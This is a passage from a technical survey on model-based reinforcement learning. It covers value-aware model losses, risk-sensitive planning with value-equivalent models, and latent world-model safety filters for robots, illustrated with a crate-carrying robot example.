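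The correction makes the model's expected value right, but not the variance. In the example with values of 10, 5 and 0, the corrected loss is 25 for both models, so training no longer favours the model without failures but doesn't rule it out either.

### Values learned from mismatched samples

MuZero uses its value loss to train the value function as well as the model, which causes a separate error even with a perfect stochastic model. For the same slow step with a wobbling load, the model samples one next state, and the environment's record contains another, drawn independently from the same distribution. The loss then trains the value of the model's state towards a target computed from the recorded state.

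Suppose the model samples a drop. Nine times out of ten, the record shows a steady load, with a target of about 17.8. The loss therefore pulls the value of dropped crates towards 0.9 × 17.8, or about 16.1. It pulls the value of a steady load towards 16.1 as well, because both states came from the same starting point.

MuZero's full loss also includes a term with m = 0, which trains the value of each real state on the rewards that followed it. This term moves the value of dropped crates back towards 0, so the learned value falls between 0 and the value that the other terms alone would produce.

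Subtracting a variance estimate ensures that state values have the right average over the model's outcomes, but the values of individual states can still be wrong. Values of 17.8 and 0 give the right average, as do 16.1 and 16.1, but only the first pair is useful for choosing actions. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues recommend training the model with the corrected loss at b = 0 and learning the value function separately, with an ordinary value loss that compares each state with its own successor.

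Neither error affects a deterministic model in this analysis, because the model has no variance of its own and its single predicted state is supposed to have the average value of 16.1.

### Predicting an average with a deterministic model

It may seem that a deterministic model could not be accurate in a random environment. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *λ-models*, proved that it can be if the only requirement is the expected value of the next state. This settled a conjecture from the work on value prediction networks. The theorem assumes that

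- the state space is compact and connected (for ordinary numerical states, it is bounded, includes its boundary and is all in one piece);
- the next-state probabilities change continuously with the current state;
- the encoder is continuous and gives every state a different latent state;
- the value function is continuous.

There is then a deterministic function f on latent states for which

V(f(z)) = expected value of the next state

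for every latent state z. The expected value must lie between the lowest and highest values of any state. Since V is continuous and the latent states form one connected piece, some latent state has exactly that value, and f can move there. The rest of the proof shows that f can make these choices in a mathematically well-behaved (measurable) way.

The crate example with three separate states fails the connectedness condition. The states are worth 17.8, 15.5 and 0, and none is worth the 16.1 needed for slow driving with a wobbling load. If a wobble could have any strength, some slight wobble might be worth exactly 16.1. The deterministic model could then predict that wobble with certainty, instead of a 90 per cent chance of a steady load and a 10 per cent chance of a drop.

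That prediction has the right value, but it contains no drop. The model can also predict the same state for an action that always leads to a value of 5 and for one that leads to 10 or 0 with equal probability, and it then cannot distinguish the two actions in any later calculation. *STORI* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of stochastic environments, states that a deterministic model fails completely when the environment randomly alters the agent's actions. The two results are compatible because *STORI* judges a model by the whole distribution of next states.

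The theorem covers only one step, and accuracy at that step may not carry over to the next. The chosen latent state has the right total value, but its immediate reward may differ from the average over the true next states. If it does, the expected value one step later is also wrong. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues found in practice that one-step accuracy was not enough for good performance, so they summed the loss over several steps. The theorem also shows only that a suitable function exists, and learning that function may be very difficult.

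When the theorem's conditions hold and the model class is flexible enough, the uncorrected sampled loss need not distort expected values, because a model with no variance can predict them correctly. That model will still have a lower loss than one with the true probabilities. The correction matters for value prediction mainly when the model class contains a good stochastic model but no equally good deterministic one.

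### Tests on random problems

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues tested the losses on 1,000 Garnet problems, which are small, randomly generated decision problems. Each had 50 states, with ten possible successors per state. A temperature setting varied the transitions from almost deterministic to almost uniform, and limiting the transition model's rank restricted its capacity. The policy was fixed and the rewards were known, so the only task was to estimate values.

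In nearly deterministic problems, correcting the b = 0 loss gave no advantage. As the transitions became more random, the corrected loss reliably gave the lowest value error, lower than both the uncorrected losses and a likelihood-style baseline. The MuZero-style loss with m = b = 1 did badly even in deterministic problems because the models started out highly random, which supports the claim that the error depends on randomness in the model. Correcting the MuZero-style loss did not fully solve the problem when the environment had little randomness. Training made the values of different states more similar faster than it reduced the model's variance, and then stopped making progress.

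The λ-models study had run a smaller test of the same kind, with 16 problems, and gives the errors as numbers. In the most random of its three settings, the average value errors were:

| Rank of the model | Iterative VAML | Maximum likelihood | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 3.38 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.27 | 2.84 |
| 50 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 2.55 |

A model of rank 50 has enough capacity to represent these environments, and at that rank both other methods predicted values almost perfectly. MuZero's error remained large, so limited capacity cannot explain it. When Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues replaced MuZero's way of learning values with ordinary value learning inside the model, its results became almost identical to those of iterative VAML.

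### Humanoid and dog tasks

The 2025 paper also compares the losses on seven difficult simulated control tasks, three with a humanoid and four with a dog. The agents used latent states of 512 numbers and one-step model predictions, and the correction used four model samples. The paper reports 20 random seeds in the text but 30 in the figure captions.

On the humanoid tasks, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance. Correcting the b = 0 loss, which trains only the model, had a smaller effect. Both corrections made less difference on the dog tasks. Overall, the agents did better with b = 0 than with b = 1, as the theory suggests.

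The results are less clear on whether stochastic models help. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks, but a deterministic model with b = 0 did best on the humanoid tasks. Both simulators are deterministic, so the advantage on the dog tasks cannot have come from representing real randomness. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues suggest that random predictions make it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors.

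Measurements of the trained models support only part of the explanation. With b = 0, the correction made the models more random, as predicted, but did not noticeably reduce their value-aware error. With b = 1, it hardly changed their randomness, even though performance improved most at this setting. The paper concludes that correcting the value function probably mattered more than correcting the model.

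### Adding a latent-prediction loss

The agents in these control experiments also used an auxiliary loss for predicting the next observation's code, which is the encoder's output for that observation. For deterministic models, this is the squared consistency loss of later MuZero systems. Unlike the value loss, it provides a useful training signal before the value estimates are accurate, which helps when rewards are rare. Used alone, however, it allows the trivial solution that Tomar and colleagues encountered, in which every observation has the same code (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*).

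An encoder can also lose information less drastically. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) shows that if the encoder assigns the same code to the physically different outcomes of two actions, the model can predict that code without error. Training a second network to recover the action from consecutive codes penalises this, because the shared code does not reveal which action the agent took.

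Sampling creates another incentive to merge outcomes. The average latent-prediction loss equals the squared error in predicting the expected next code plus the next code's variance. If the loss's gradient also passes through the encoding of the next observation, training can reduce this variance by giving different outcomes similar codes. The usual remedy, which de Vries and colleagues used, is a stop-gradient, which treats the next code as fixed when the gradient is computed. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) proved in *Bridging State and History Representations* that the loss then has solutions that predict the expected next code correctly. Without the stop-gradient, this is not guaranteed in random environments. On simulated robots, removing the stop-gradient lowered the agents' rewards and left the 50-dimensional codes varying along far fewer dimensions.

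Even with a stop-gradient, the auxiliary loss can conflict with the value loss. Predicting the average of the next codes minimizes the auxiliary loss, but minimizing the value loss requires a code whose value is the average of the next values. Suppose the encoder represents a dropped load as 0 and a steady load as 1, and the average next code for slow driving with a wobbling load is 0.9. If V(z) = 17.8z, that code has the correct value of 16.1. If V(z) = 17.8z², its value is only 14.5, and a code of about 0.95 would minimize the value loss. Training on both losses then produces a code between the two, which minimizes neither loss exactly.

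In a random environment, the two losses agree in general only if the value function is affine in the code, meaning a weighted sum of its components plus a constant. For value functions of this form, *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) shows that the value error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a sum of two terms, one for the reward error and one for the error in the expected next code. In a deterministic environment, there is only one next code to predict, so the two losses agree for any value function.

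Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, studied linear networks with a fixed policy. Under their assumptions about the rewards, adding latent prediction to value learning still allowed a solution with no value error, while adding observation reconstruction could make such a solution impossible. Adding latent prediction worked better than adding reconstruction in three of five small arcade games. Used alone, latent prediction did much worse than reconstruction and learned no useful features in several games. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) also reports that latent prediction was crucial in some environments and harmful in others.

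### How much value-aware agents depend on it

The λ-models study attributed much of iterative VAML's poor reputation to the design of earlier agents, which predicted observations directly. When Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues removed both the latent space and the auxiliary loss, iterative VAML diverged so badly that none of eight runs got past 100,000 steps. With both, it performed about as well as MuZero in their deterministic tasks. They concluded that the auxiliary loss was necessary for good performance, although this test cannot separate its effect from the latent space's.

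In later tests by Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, iterative VAML with a latent space but no auxiliary loss remained stable but failed completely on the humanoid tasks. Agents trained with only the auxiliary loss also failed on those tasks. The earlier λ-models study found that on easier tasks, such as a two-legged walker, the auxiliary loss alone did about as well as it did when combined with either value loss.

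The λ-models paper also added random noise to the actions in a humanoid running task. With little noise, all the agents kept their performance. With the most noise, MuZero fell to the level of an agent trained without any value-aware model loss, while iterative VAML kept some of its advantage. The paper attributed the difference to MuZero's biased value learning. However, its models were deterministic, and the later analysis finds no such bias for deterministic models. The auxiliary loss may be part of the explanation, since it pulls the predicted code towards an average whose value can be wrong, and MuZero then trains the value function on that code. The experiment did not test this, because every agent used the auxiliary loss.

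## Using a model fitted to average return to avoid rare bad outcomes

Correcting the sampled loss gives a model the right expected value but does not fit it to the spread of outcomes. A planner needs that spread to avoid rare disasters, though not to maximise average reward. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that risk-averse planning in a value-equivalent model does not in general lead to risk-averse behaviour in the environment, even if the model gives the exact value of every policy.

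### Measures of risk

The return is the discounted sum of rewards in a single run. A risk measure assigns a number to the whole probability distribution of the return, and a risk-sensitive planner looks for the policy with the highest number. The mean, which is the ordinary value, is the simplest risk measure. Two others are common:

- The mean-variance criterion is the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ > 0 sets the penalty for variability.
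- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level τ is the average return over the worst fraction τ of runs. At τ = 0.1 it is the average of the worst 10 per cent, and at τ = 1 it is the plain mean.

The altered crate model, in which slow driving never drops a wobbling load, badly overestimates CVaR. Starting from a wobbling load, the careful policy has an average return of 15.5 in both the model and the environment. In the environment, the crates drop on the first step with probability 0.1, giving a return of 1, the lowest possible, so the worst 10 per cent of runs average 1. In the altered model, the robot receives a reward of at least 1 on every step forever, so every run returns at least 10.

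### One state and two actions

Kastner and colleagues use a simpler example, with one state, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2. Action a always gives a reward of 0. Action b gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability on each step, so every policy has a value of 0. In the model, both actions always give a reward of 0. Every policy therefore has the same value in the model as in the environment, and the model is properly value equivalent for all policies.

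Always choosing b gives a return of

±1 ± 1/2 ± 1/4 ± 1/8 …

The random signs work like the binary digits of a random number, so the return is uniform between −2 and 2. Its variance is 4²/12 = 4/3. The worst 10 per cent of returns lie between −2 and −1.6 and average −1.8.

| Always choosing b | Environment | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 4/3 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 10% | −1.8 | 0 |

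A risk-averse planner should choose a, but the two actions tie in the model, so the planner may choose b. The problem can also arise without a tie. If b's reward were 0.01 higher per step in both the environment and the model, its mean return would be 0.02, and a planner using the model would strictly prefer b under either risk measure, even though the worst 10 per cent of b's true returns would still average −1.78.

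A model fitted to average return is easy to produce by accident. If rewards of 1 and −1 are equally likely, a network trained with squared error to predict them learns their average, 0.

### The impossibility theorem and its lower bound

Kastner and colleagues proved that planning for a risk measure in a properly value-equivalent model is guaranteed to give a policy that is optimal for that measure in the environment only if the measure is an increasing function of the mean return.

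The proof is short. Take two return distributions with the same mean, and suppose the risk measure ranks one above the other. Build a process with a single decision, in which each action pays out according to one of the distributions. A model in which both actions pay their common mean for certain is properly value equivalent, but in this model they tie, so the planner may choose the worse one. The measure must therefore give the same number to any two distributions with the same mean. (The word "increasing" only excludes measures that favour low returns. Planning for a decreasing function of the mean would carry over too.)

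How much a planner can lose depends on how cautious it is. Kastner and colleagues consider spectral risk measures, which rank outcomes from worst to best and take a weighted average, with weights that never rise as the outcomes improve. CVaR at level τ is one of these. It weights the worst fraction τ equally and ignores the rest. The first version of the paper proves that if a measure gives no weight to the best fraction ε of outcomes, there is a process and a properly value-equivalent model for which the planner's loss in every state is at least

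ε R_max / (1 − γ)

where R_max is the largest reward. For CVaR at level 0.1, ε is 0.9. With a discount of 1/2 and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is exactly the loss in the one-state example. At level 0.5 it is 1, and at level 0.01 it is 1.98. The later version extends the formula to measures that give the best outcomes some weight, but the extension cannot be right as stated, because it implies a positive loss for the plain mean.

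The proof uses the one-state process with a discount of 1/2. With a discount of 0.99, the loss in the same process would be far smaller than the formula suggests, because many independent rewards largely cancel out. The standard deviation of the return would be about 7, while the largest possible return is 100. Losses close to the maximum require persistent bad luck, such as an accident that ends the robot's work.

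The theorem also concerns the worst case among equivalent models, and planning with the true model loses no performance. But training may not find the true model, because the uncorrected sampled loss favours models with too little randomness.

### Matching the whole distribution of returns

One fix is to fit the model to the full distribution of returns instead of its mean. The distributional Bellman operator takes a return distribution for each state and produces the distribution of the immediate reward plus γ times the return from the next state. Kastner and colleagues call two models distribution equivalent if this operator gives the same result in both for every policy and return distribution in chosen sets. In the limit of many applications of the operator, this becomes proper distribution equivalence, which requires each policy in the set to have the same return distribution in both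 models.

If every policy has the same distribution of returns in the model as in the environment, a policy that is optimal in the model for any risk measure is also optimal in the environment. The best policy for a risk measure may depend on the rewards earned so far, but Kastner and colleagues consider only policies that choose actions based on the current state. Among those, there may be no policy that is best from every state, but any two of them still rank the same in the model as in the environment.

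Learning such a model exactly is not feasible. In the one-state example, if the learner starts by assuming a return of 0, one update for action b gives two possible returns, two updates give four, and ten give 1,024. A program has to store an approximation, such as a histogram or a fixed number of quantiles, and approximate again after every update, so it never has the exact distribution to fit the model to.

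A model that is accurate everywhere would also give approximately correct values for all risk measures. *Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2024) shows, in a counterpart of the simulation lemma, that the probability of a return below any given threshold differs between model and environment by at most the total difference between their probabilities for whole trajectories. If those threshold probabilities are within d and returns span a range of width B, then CVaR at level τ is within Bd/τ of its true value, so the same guarantee for rarer outcomes requires a more accurate model. For returns between −2 and 2 and d = 0.01, the error is at most 0.4 at level 0.1. At level 0.01 the bound is 4, the entire range of returns, so it guarantees nothing.

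Even an exact match covers only risks that affect the reward. The model in which the shuttle never moves still passes, because the shuttle's return is certain. The crate model can also pass if it predicts that every dropped crate lands on the floor and none lands on somebody's foot.

### Matching chosen statistics

As a practical alternative, Kastner and colleagues choose a list of statistics of the return, such as its mean and its second moment (the mean of its square). A model is properly equivalent for those statistics if, under every policy, they have the same values in the model as in the environment. Proper value equivalence is the special case in which the list contains only the mean.

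The method works best if the list is Bellman-closed, which means that the statistics before a step can be computed from those after it. The first two moments have this property. For action b in the one-state example, the mean return is 0, so the second moment m satisfies

m = 1 + (1/2)² m

and m = 4/3. In the model that always pays 0, m is 0, so adding the second moment rules that model out.

If a model matches a set of return statistics for all policies, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment for any risk measure that is a linear combination of those statistics. The same argument works for any other function of them. Variance, for example, is the second moment minus the square of the mean, so a model that matches the first two moments for all policies suffices for the mean-variance criterion.

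It does not suffice for CVaR. Compare the uniform return between −2 and 2 with a gamble that loses 11.5 with probability 0.01 and otherwise gains 0.116. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4/3:

| | Uniform return | Rare large loss |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level 0.1 | −1.8 | −1.04 |
| CVaR at level 0.01 | −1.98 | −11.5 |

A model that matches only the mean and variance of return can replace one gamble with the other, and the dangerous gamble looks safer when judged by CVaR at level 0.1. The mean and variance do limit how low CVaR can be. By a standard inequality, CVaR at level τ is at least the mean minus √((1 − τ)/τ) standard deviations. This limit is one standard deviation below the mean at level 0.5 but almost ten at level 0.01, where the rare large loss reaches it.

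More moments would narrow the range, but any finite number leaves some of the distribution's shape undetermined. Averages of other functions of the return do no better. Kastner and colleagues show that the first m moments cover every risk measure that any Bellman-closed list of m such averages covers in this way.

### Grid worlds and option trading

Kastner and colleagues tested the two-moment version on three grid worlds:

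- In four rooms, where the agent again slipped on a fifth of its moves, some squares paid a small reward for an intended move and a large penalty for a slip, with a slightly positive average. Rewards of 1 and −3.9, for instance, would average 0.02.
- In windy cliffs, the agent moved at random with probability 1/3. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling off.
- In frozen lake, on an 8 × 8 grid, a move went in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise sideways. The goal paid 1, a hole paid −1, and an episode that reached neither in 200 steps paid 0.

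The experiment used 20 learned models of each kind in each world. Each model was used to plan for CVaR at level 0.5, and the resulting policy was run 1,000 times. The two-moment models gave better policies than properly value-equivalent models in all three worlds. The theorem on matched statistics does not cover this result, because two moments do not determine CVaR. Level 0.5 is only moderately cautious, so the experiment provides little evidence about disasters that happen one time in a hundred.

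Training covered 1,000 randomly chosen policies, but the theory requires covering every policy. Frozen lake alone has about 3 × 10³⁸ deterministic policies. Kastner and colleagues list this gap as a limitation, along with the lack of performance bounds for risk measures that the chosen statistics do not cover.

The continuous task was to decide when to exercise an option to buy a stock. The state was the stock price and the time left, and the agent could hold or exercise. Training used simulated prices, and testing used real prices of ten Dow Jones stocks from 2016 to 2019. The experiment added either a statistics-matching model or a properly value-equivalent one to an existing risk-sensitive, model-free algorithm, and trained policies for ten CVaR levels. After 10,000 interactions, the statistics-matching version did significantly better across ten random seeds at all levels below about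 0.8. The value-equivalent version had the same amount of data but performed poorly at the more cautious levels, as the lower bound would suggest.

The advantage over a maximum likelihood model was larger when six irrelevant dimensions were added to the state than when two were, which fits the usual argument for decision-aware learning.

The loss for this larger task was simpler than the one in the theory. It averaged

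(s(x′) − s(x̃′))²

where x′ is the recorded next state, x̃′ is one sampled from the model, and s gives the learned statistics of the return. This has the same form as the uncorrected sampled value loss, so with a random model it should have the same bias. In the earlier example with outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0, it is lower for the model that always predicts 5 than for the true probabilities, whether s contains quantiles or the first two moments. Subtracting the model's variance would fix this for moments. For quantiles the two models would then tie, because each quantile averages 5 in both. The option results are encouraging, but they don't show that this loss finds models with the right tail.

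### Risk-aware planning since 2024

Much of the later work concerns how to plan for risk with a good model already available. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making under Risk* (2026) notes that most risk criteria are non-linear in the return distribution and have no simple Bellman equation. The classical remedy for CVaR of the total return is to add a continuous variable to the state. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this approach whose Bellman operator converges from any bounded starting function. This suggests that a model could be fitted to CVaR by training it on value functions of the enlarged state. However, the paper's guarantees cover planning and value learning, not fitting a transition model.

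Some risk measures are easier to fit. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) works with processes of fixed length and no discounting. The entropic risk of a return G is

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)]

where E denotes the average and a larger β means more caution. Without discounting, the exponential of a sum of rewards is a product, so the average inside the logarithm has its own step-by-step equation. A model could therefore match this single statistic and cover this one measure. It is also sensitive to rare disasters. With β = 1, the uniform return scores −0.6 and the rare large loss −6.9, although their means and variances are equal. With discounting the statistic is no longer Bellman-closed, since each step back changes β.

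*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which MuZero uses, to store a distribution of returns for each action instead of an average. After n simulations, the expected error in the estimated risk at the root is at most of order 1/√n, plus any error from compressing the distributions. In the paper's experiments, this method reduced catastrophic outcomes on tasks where the risk-averse choice differed from the one with the best average. The error is measured relative to the simulator that the search samples from, so given the one-state model that always gives a reward of 0, the search would converge to a risk of 0 for action b. With a deterministic model like MuZero's, the search would likewise have no environmental randomness to measure.

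Their target is also a nested CVaR, which applies the risk measure at every step instead of once to the total. If b is always chosen in the one-state example, the worst 10 per cent of outcomes at each step give a reward of −1, so the nested value is −2, while the CVaR of the total is −1.8. At level 0.5, the nested value is still −2, but the CVaR of the total is −1. A guarantee for one version is therefore not a guarantee for the other.

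Other recent systems use more of the predicted distribution. *RS-Diffuser* (2026) guides a planner with a learned return distribution and lets the user set how cautious it is at run time. It had the best overall results on a benchmark with rare, severe penalties, though this does not guarantee similar results elsewhere. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) notes that even when a model predicts a full distribution, planning with only the mean can change the decisions.

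A learned distribution can also be wrong. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) looks for states where the learned return distributions imply a material difference in risk between actions, then checks that difference with repeated runs in the environment. This tests the distributions more directly than average prediction error does, although the paper does not claim that its findings carry over to learned transition models. A model's uncertainty about its own predictions cannot replace this check. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) argues that this uncertainty fails as a risk signal, based on a study of a simulated robot among 12 obstacles.

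*Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Rowland, Wenliang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model-based method can approximate return distributions with close to the fewest samples any method would need to guarantee the same accuracy. The method assumes that the learner can sample transitions from any state and action, which a robot learning from its own past driving cannot do.

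The widest extension covers new rewards as well as new risk measures. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for learning how a fixed policy's discounted time is divided among states, and how that division varies from run to run. The average division would not be enough, because a policy that spends 1 per cent of its time near people on average might spend 1 per cent there in every run, or all its time there in one run in a hundred. Because the method distinguishes these cases, it can be used to compute the return distribution for any deterministic reward without further training.

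For the crate robot, an operator could set a reward of 1 for a crate landing on somebody's foot and compute the risk of injury, even though the original reward did not include it. The states would have to distinguish a crate on a foot from one on the floor, and the data would have to include such accidents. The exact result holds for one policy at a time, so a planner that switched to a faster policy would need to learn the distribution again. In practice, Wiltzer and colleagues approximate the distribution with a finite set of generative models.

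## Safety filters built on latent world models

A learned model can be used to compute a new risk only if its states distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones. A robot that sees through a camera has to learn those states as well as the transitions between them. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it may lead to failure. Several recent filters make this check inside a world model, the usual name in robotics for an encoder and a latent model learned from sensor data. Most world models are fitted to predict images or their encodings rather than safety, so a separate classifier has to infer safety from the latent state.

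### How the filter decides

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced a filter with four parts:

1. The encoder turns camera images and other readings into a latent state z.
2. The latent dynamics predict the next latent state z′ after an action.
3. The failure classifier ℓ(z) gives a positive score to safe states and a negative score to failures. It learns from labelled images of both.
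4. The safety value function V(z) gives the worst score the robot will meet from z onwards if it does its best to avoid failure.

The value function satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)] }

where E is the average over the model's predictions. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so later gains can make up for an accident. The minimum rules that out. If V(z) is negative, failure is unavoidable in the model, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. An example is a robot that has already jerked an open bag of sweets too hard. The filter lets an action through if its predicted value is above a threshold close to zero, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. Control engineers call this calculation Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. An exact solution is infeasible for a latent state of several hundred numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues added a discount factor and approximated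 V by reinforcement learning inside the model. They started each imagined run from a real observation and stopped it after 25 steps to limit drift.

For the crate robot, let ℓ be 1 for a steady or wobbling load and −1 for a dropped one. Driving slowly keeps a steady load steady, so V(steady) = 1. With a wobbling load, slow driving scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and fast driving scores 0. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 would therefore block fast driving but allow slow driving. Slow driving would pass despite its 10 per cent chance of a drop because the equation averages over outcomes. Nakamura and colleagues note that a risk measure such as CVaR, or the worst of several samples, could replace the average.

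In tests, the learned safety monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984 (1 would mean no errors), and the filter reduced safety violations by 63.6 per cent compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. On a real robot arm, the filter let a person lift an open bag of sweets by remote control and corrected movements that would have spilled them. Even a perfect solution of the equation would assure safety only relative to the training data and the model's representation of the world.

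### Failures that the sensors do not show

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested what happens when sensors do not detect a hazard. They gave a robot arm two cooking tasks, each with and without a second sensor.

In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. With a colour camera and an infrared camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it failed to lift the pan in 85 per cent of trials. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, because the current observation does not reveal whether the state is safe.

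In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, and spilling more than five grains counted as a failure. The camera shows a spill once it happens, but a full bottle looks just like an empty one beforehand, which creates a prediction gap. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the arm's finger made this mistake once.

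Kim and colleagues propose separate checks for estimation gaps and prediction gaps. For estimation gaps, they measure the fraction of uncertainty about the safety label that the observation removes. In the wax task, this was 0.22 for the colour image and 0.80 for the infrared image. A classifier using the colour image was right 87 per cent of the time, so accuracy alone would have made the problem look much smaller. In the rice task, the colour image scored 0.96 because it shows spills. Finding a prediction gap requires running the model forward and comparing its predictions with later failures.

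To fix the problem in the wax task, they trained the model to reconstruct infrared images from colour images. The resulting filter needed only a colour camera when deployed, and it lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still could not tell how hot the wax was, so it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared input. The extra training seems to have taught the model that lifting the pan helps, but not when to lift it.

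For the rice task, the researchers left the model unchanged and adjusted the filter's threshold using recorded spills. The camera-only filter then refused any action with a predicted spill probability of 0.02 or more, while the threshold for the filter with touch was 0.24. With a full bottle, rice spilled in 14 per cent of trials with each filter, close to the target of 12 per cent. With an empty bottle, the camera-only filter allowed 18 per cent of the harmless pours and the filter with touch allowed 60 per cent.

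### Information that the encoder drops

An encoder can also discard information that the sensors capture. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) studied whether training a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) preserves a system's unstable modes, the directions in which small deviations grow by themselves, such as the lean of a balanced pole. A JEPA learns to predict the code of the next observation, and a second loss keeps the codes spread out so that they cannot all become the same.

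For linear systems, they proved that a controller using only the latent state can stabilise the system if and only if every mode that does not die out by itself can be recovered from the sequence of latent states. They also proved that JEPA training does not ensure this. A simplified version of their argument uses a state with two parts, x and y, and an action a:

x′ = 1.1x + a

y′ = 0.9y + a

An encoder that keeps only y can predict its next code without error. If y has a bell-shaped distribution, rescaling it also gives the codes the spread that minimizes the second loss. The encoder can therefore minimize both losses while dropping x, the only unstable part. A controller that receives only y will choose the same actions whether x starts at 0.01 or −0.01, and after 50 steps the gap between the two values of x will have grown from 0.02 to more than 2.

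As a remedy, Toso and colleagues train another network to recover a sequence of actions from the latent states before and after it. If the recovery is exact, the encoder cannot have dropped any direction that actions can reach in that many steps. Exact recovery needs a latent state with at least as many dimensions as the full action sequence, so in practice the loss only encourages the encoder to keep these directions.

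They tested it on a simulated cart-pole seen through a camera. A linear controller designed from the latent model failed in all ten trials with standard JEPA training and succeeded in all ten with the new loss. Planners that searched over action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials with either kind of model, so the standard encoder had kept some information that the linear controller could not use. The difference between models was clearer when planning for a two-legged walker, which moved 9.15 metres on average with the new loss, at most 0.66 metres with the standard models, and 14.43 metres with the true simulator.

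### Contaminated fibers, cells and overlap

A fiber is the set of all states that share a latent value. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calls a fiber contaminated for an action if the action is safe from one of its states and hazardous from another. A filter that receives only the latent value and the action has to make the same decision for both states, so it is wrong about one of them, and a better classifier cannot fix this. Unlike the model in the example with outcomes G, M and F, the latent model here may predict its own next state perfectly. A second encoder helps only if the safe and hazardous states produce different observations. It could detect an obstacle that the first encoder ignored, but not rice in an opaque bottle.

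Contaminated fibers can almost never be observed directly in recorded data, because latent values are continuous and no two transitions share the same one. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian therefore group similar latent values into clusters and similar actions into bins. Each pairing of a cluster with a bin is a cell. A transition counts as a hazard if a backup policy, such as braking, can no longer prevent failure after the action. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

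Suppose that 100 safe transitions and 20 hazards fall into four cells, and that the filter must accept no recorded hazard:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards | Decision | Safe transitions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | accept | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 | refuse | 30 |
| C | 20 | 5 | refuse | 20 |
| D | 10 | 14 | refuse | 10 |

The overlap is 60/100 = 0.6, and no filter with one decision per cell can refuse fewer safe transitions. To prove this in general, let cell j hold a_j safe transitions and b_j hazards. A filter that accepts no hazard has to refuse every cell with b_j ≥ 1, along with all the safe transitions in it. The share of safe transitions it refuses is therefore at least

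(sum of a_j over cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (sum of all a_j)

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses only those cells reaches this minimum.

The result applies to the recorded data and the chosen cells. Catching the single hazard in cell B requires 30 refusals. If a finer grouping put that hazard in a cell with just one safe transition, the overlap would fall to 0.31. Overlap is therefore useful for comparing latents at the same resolution, but it does not limit a trained classifier, which can make different decisions within a cell.

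### A bound on accepted hazards

The filter that Mootz, Amani and Akhavian deploy uses such a classifier to score each pair of latent value and action, and rejects the action if the score reaches a threshold τ. Conformal calibration sets τ using hazards held out from training. For n such hazards and a permitted miss rate δ, τ is the k-th smallest of their scores, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. The probability that the filter accepts a new hazard is then at most δ.

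The proof requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the n calibration scores and the new score would not change their joint distribution. Apart from ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The filter accepts the new hazard only if its score is among the k lowest, which has a probability of at most k/(n + 1). With 598 calibration hazards and δ = 0.02, k is 11 and the bound is 11/599, or about 1.8 per cent. The bound holds even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier usually refuses more safe actions.

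The bound holds only if the encoder and classifier are fixed before calibration and don't change afterward. It also requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards, so bounding the miss rate at one in a thousand takes 999. If the backup policy always keeps a recoverable state recoverable, the same bound applies to the probability of leaving the recoverable states in one step.

Exchangeability is the assumption least likely to hold in practice. The calibration hazards in this study came from random actions, but a planner chooses its actions for a purpose and may meet different hazards. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian leave this case to future work. The bound also covers only one hazard at a time. If a planner proposed 35 independent hazards and the filter missed each with probability 0.02, the filter would have about a 50% chance of accepting at least one.

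### Three places to use safety labels

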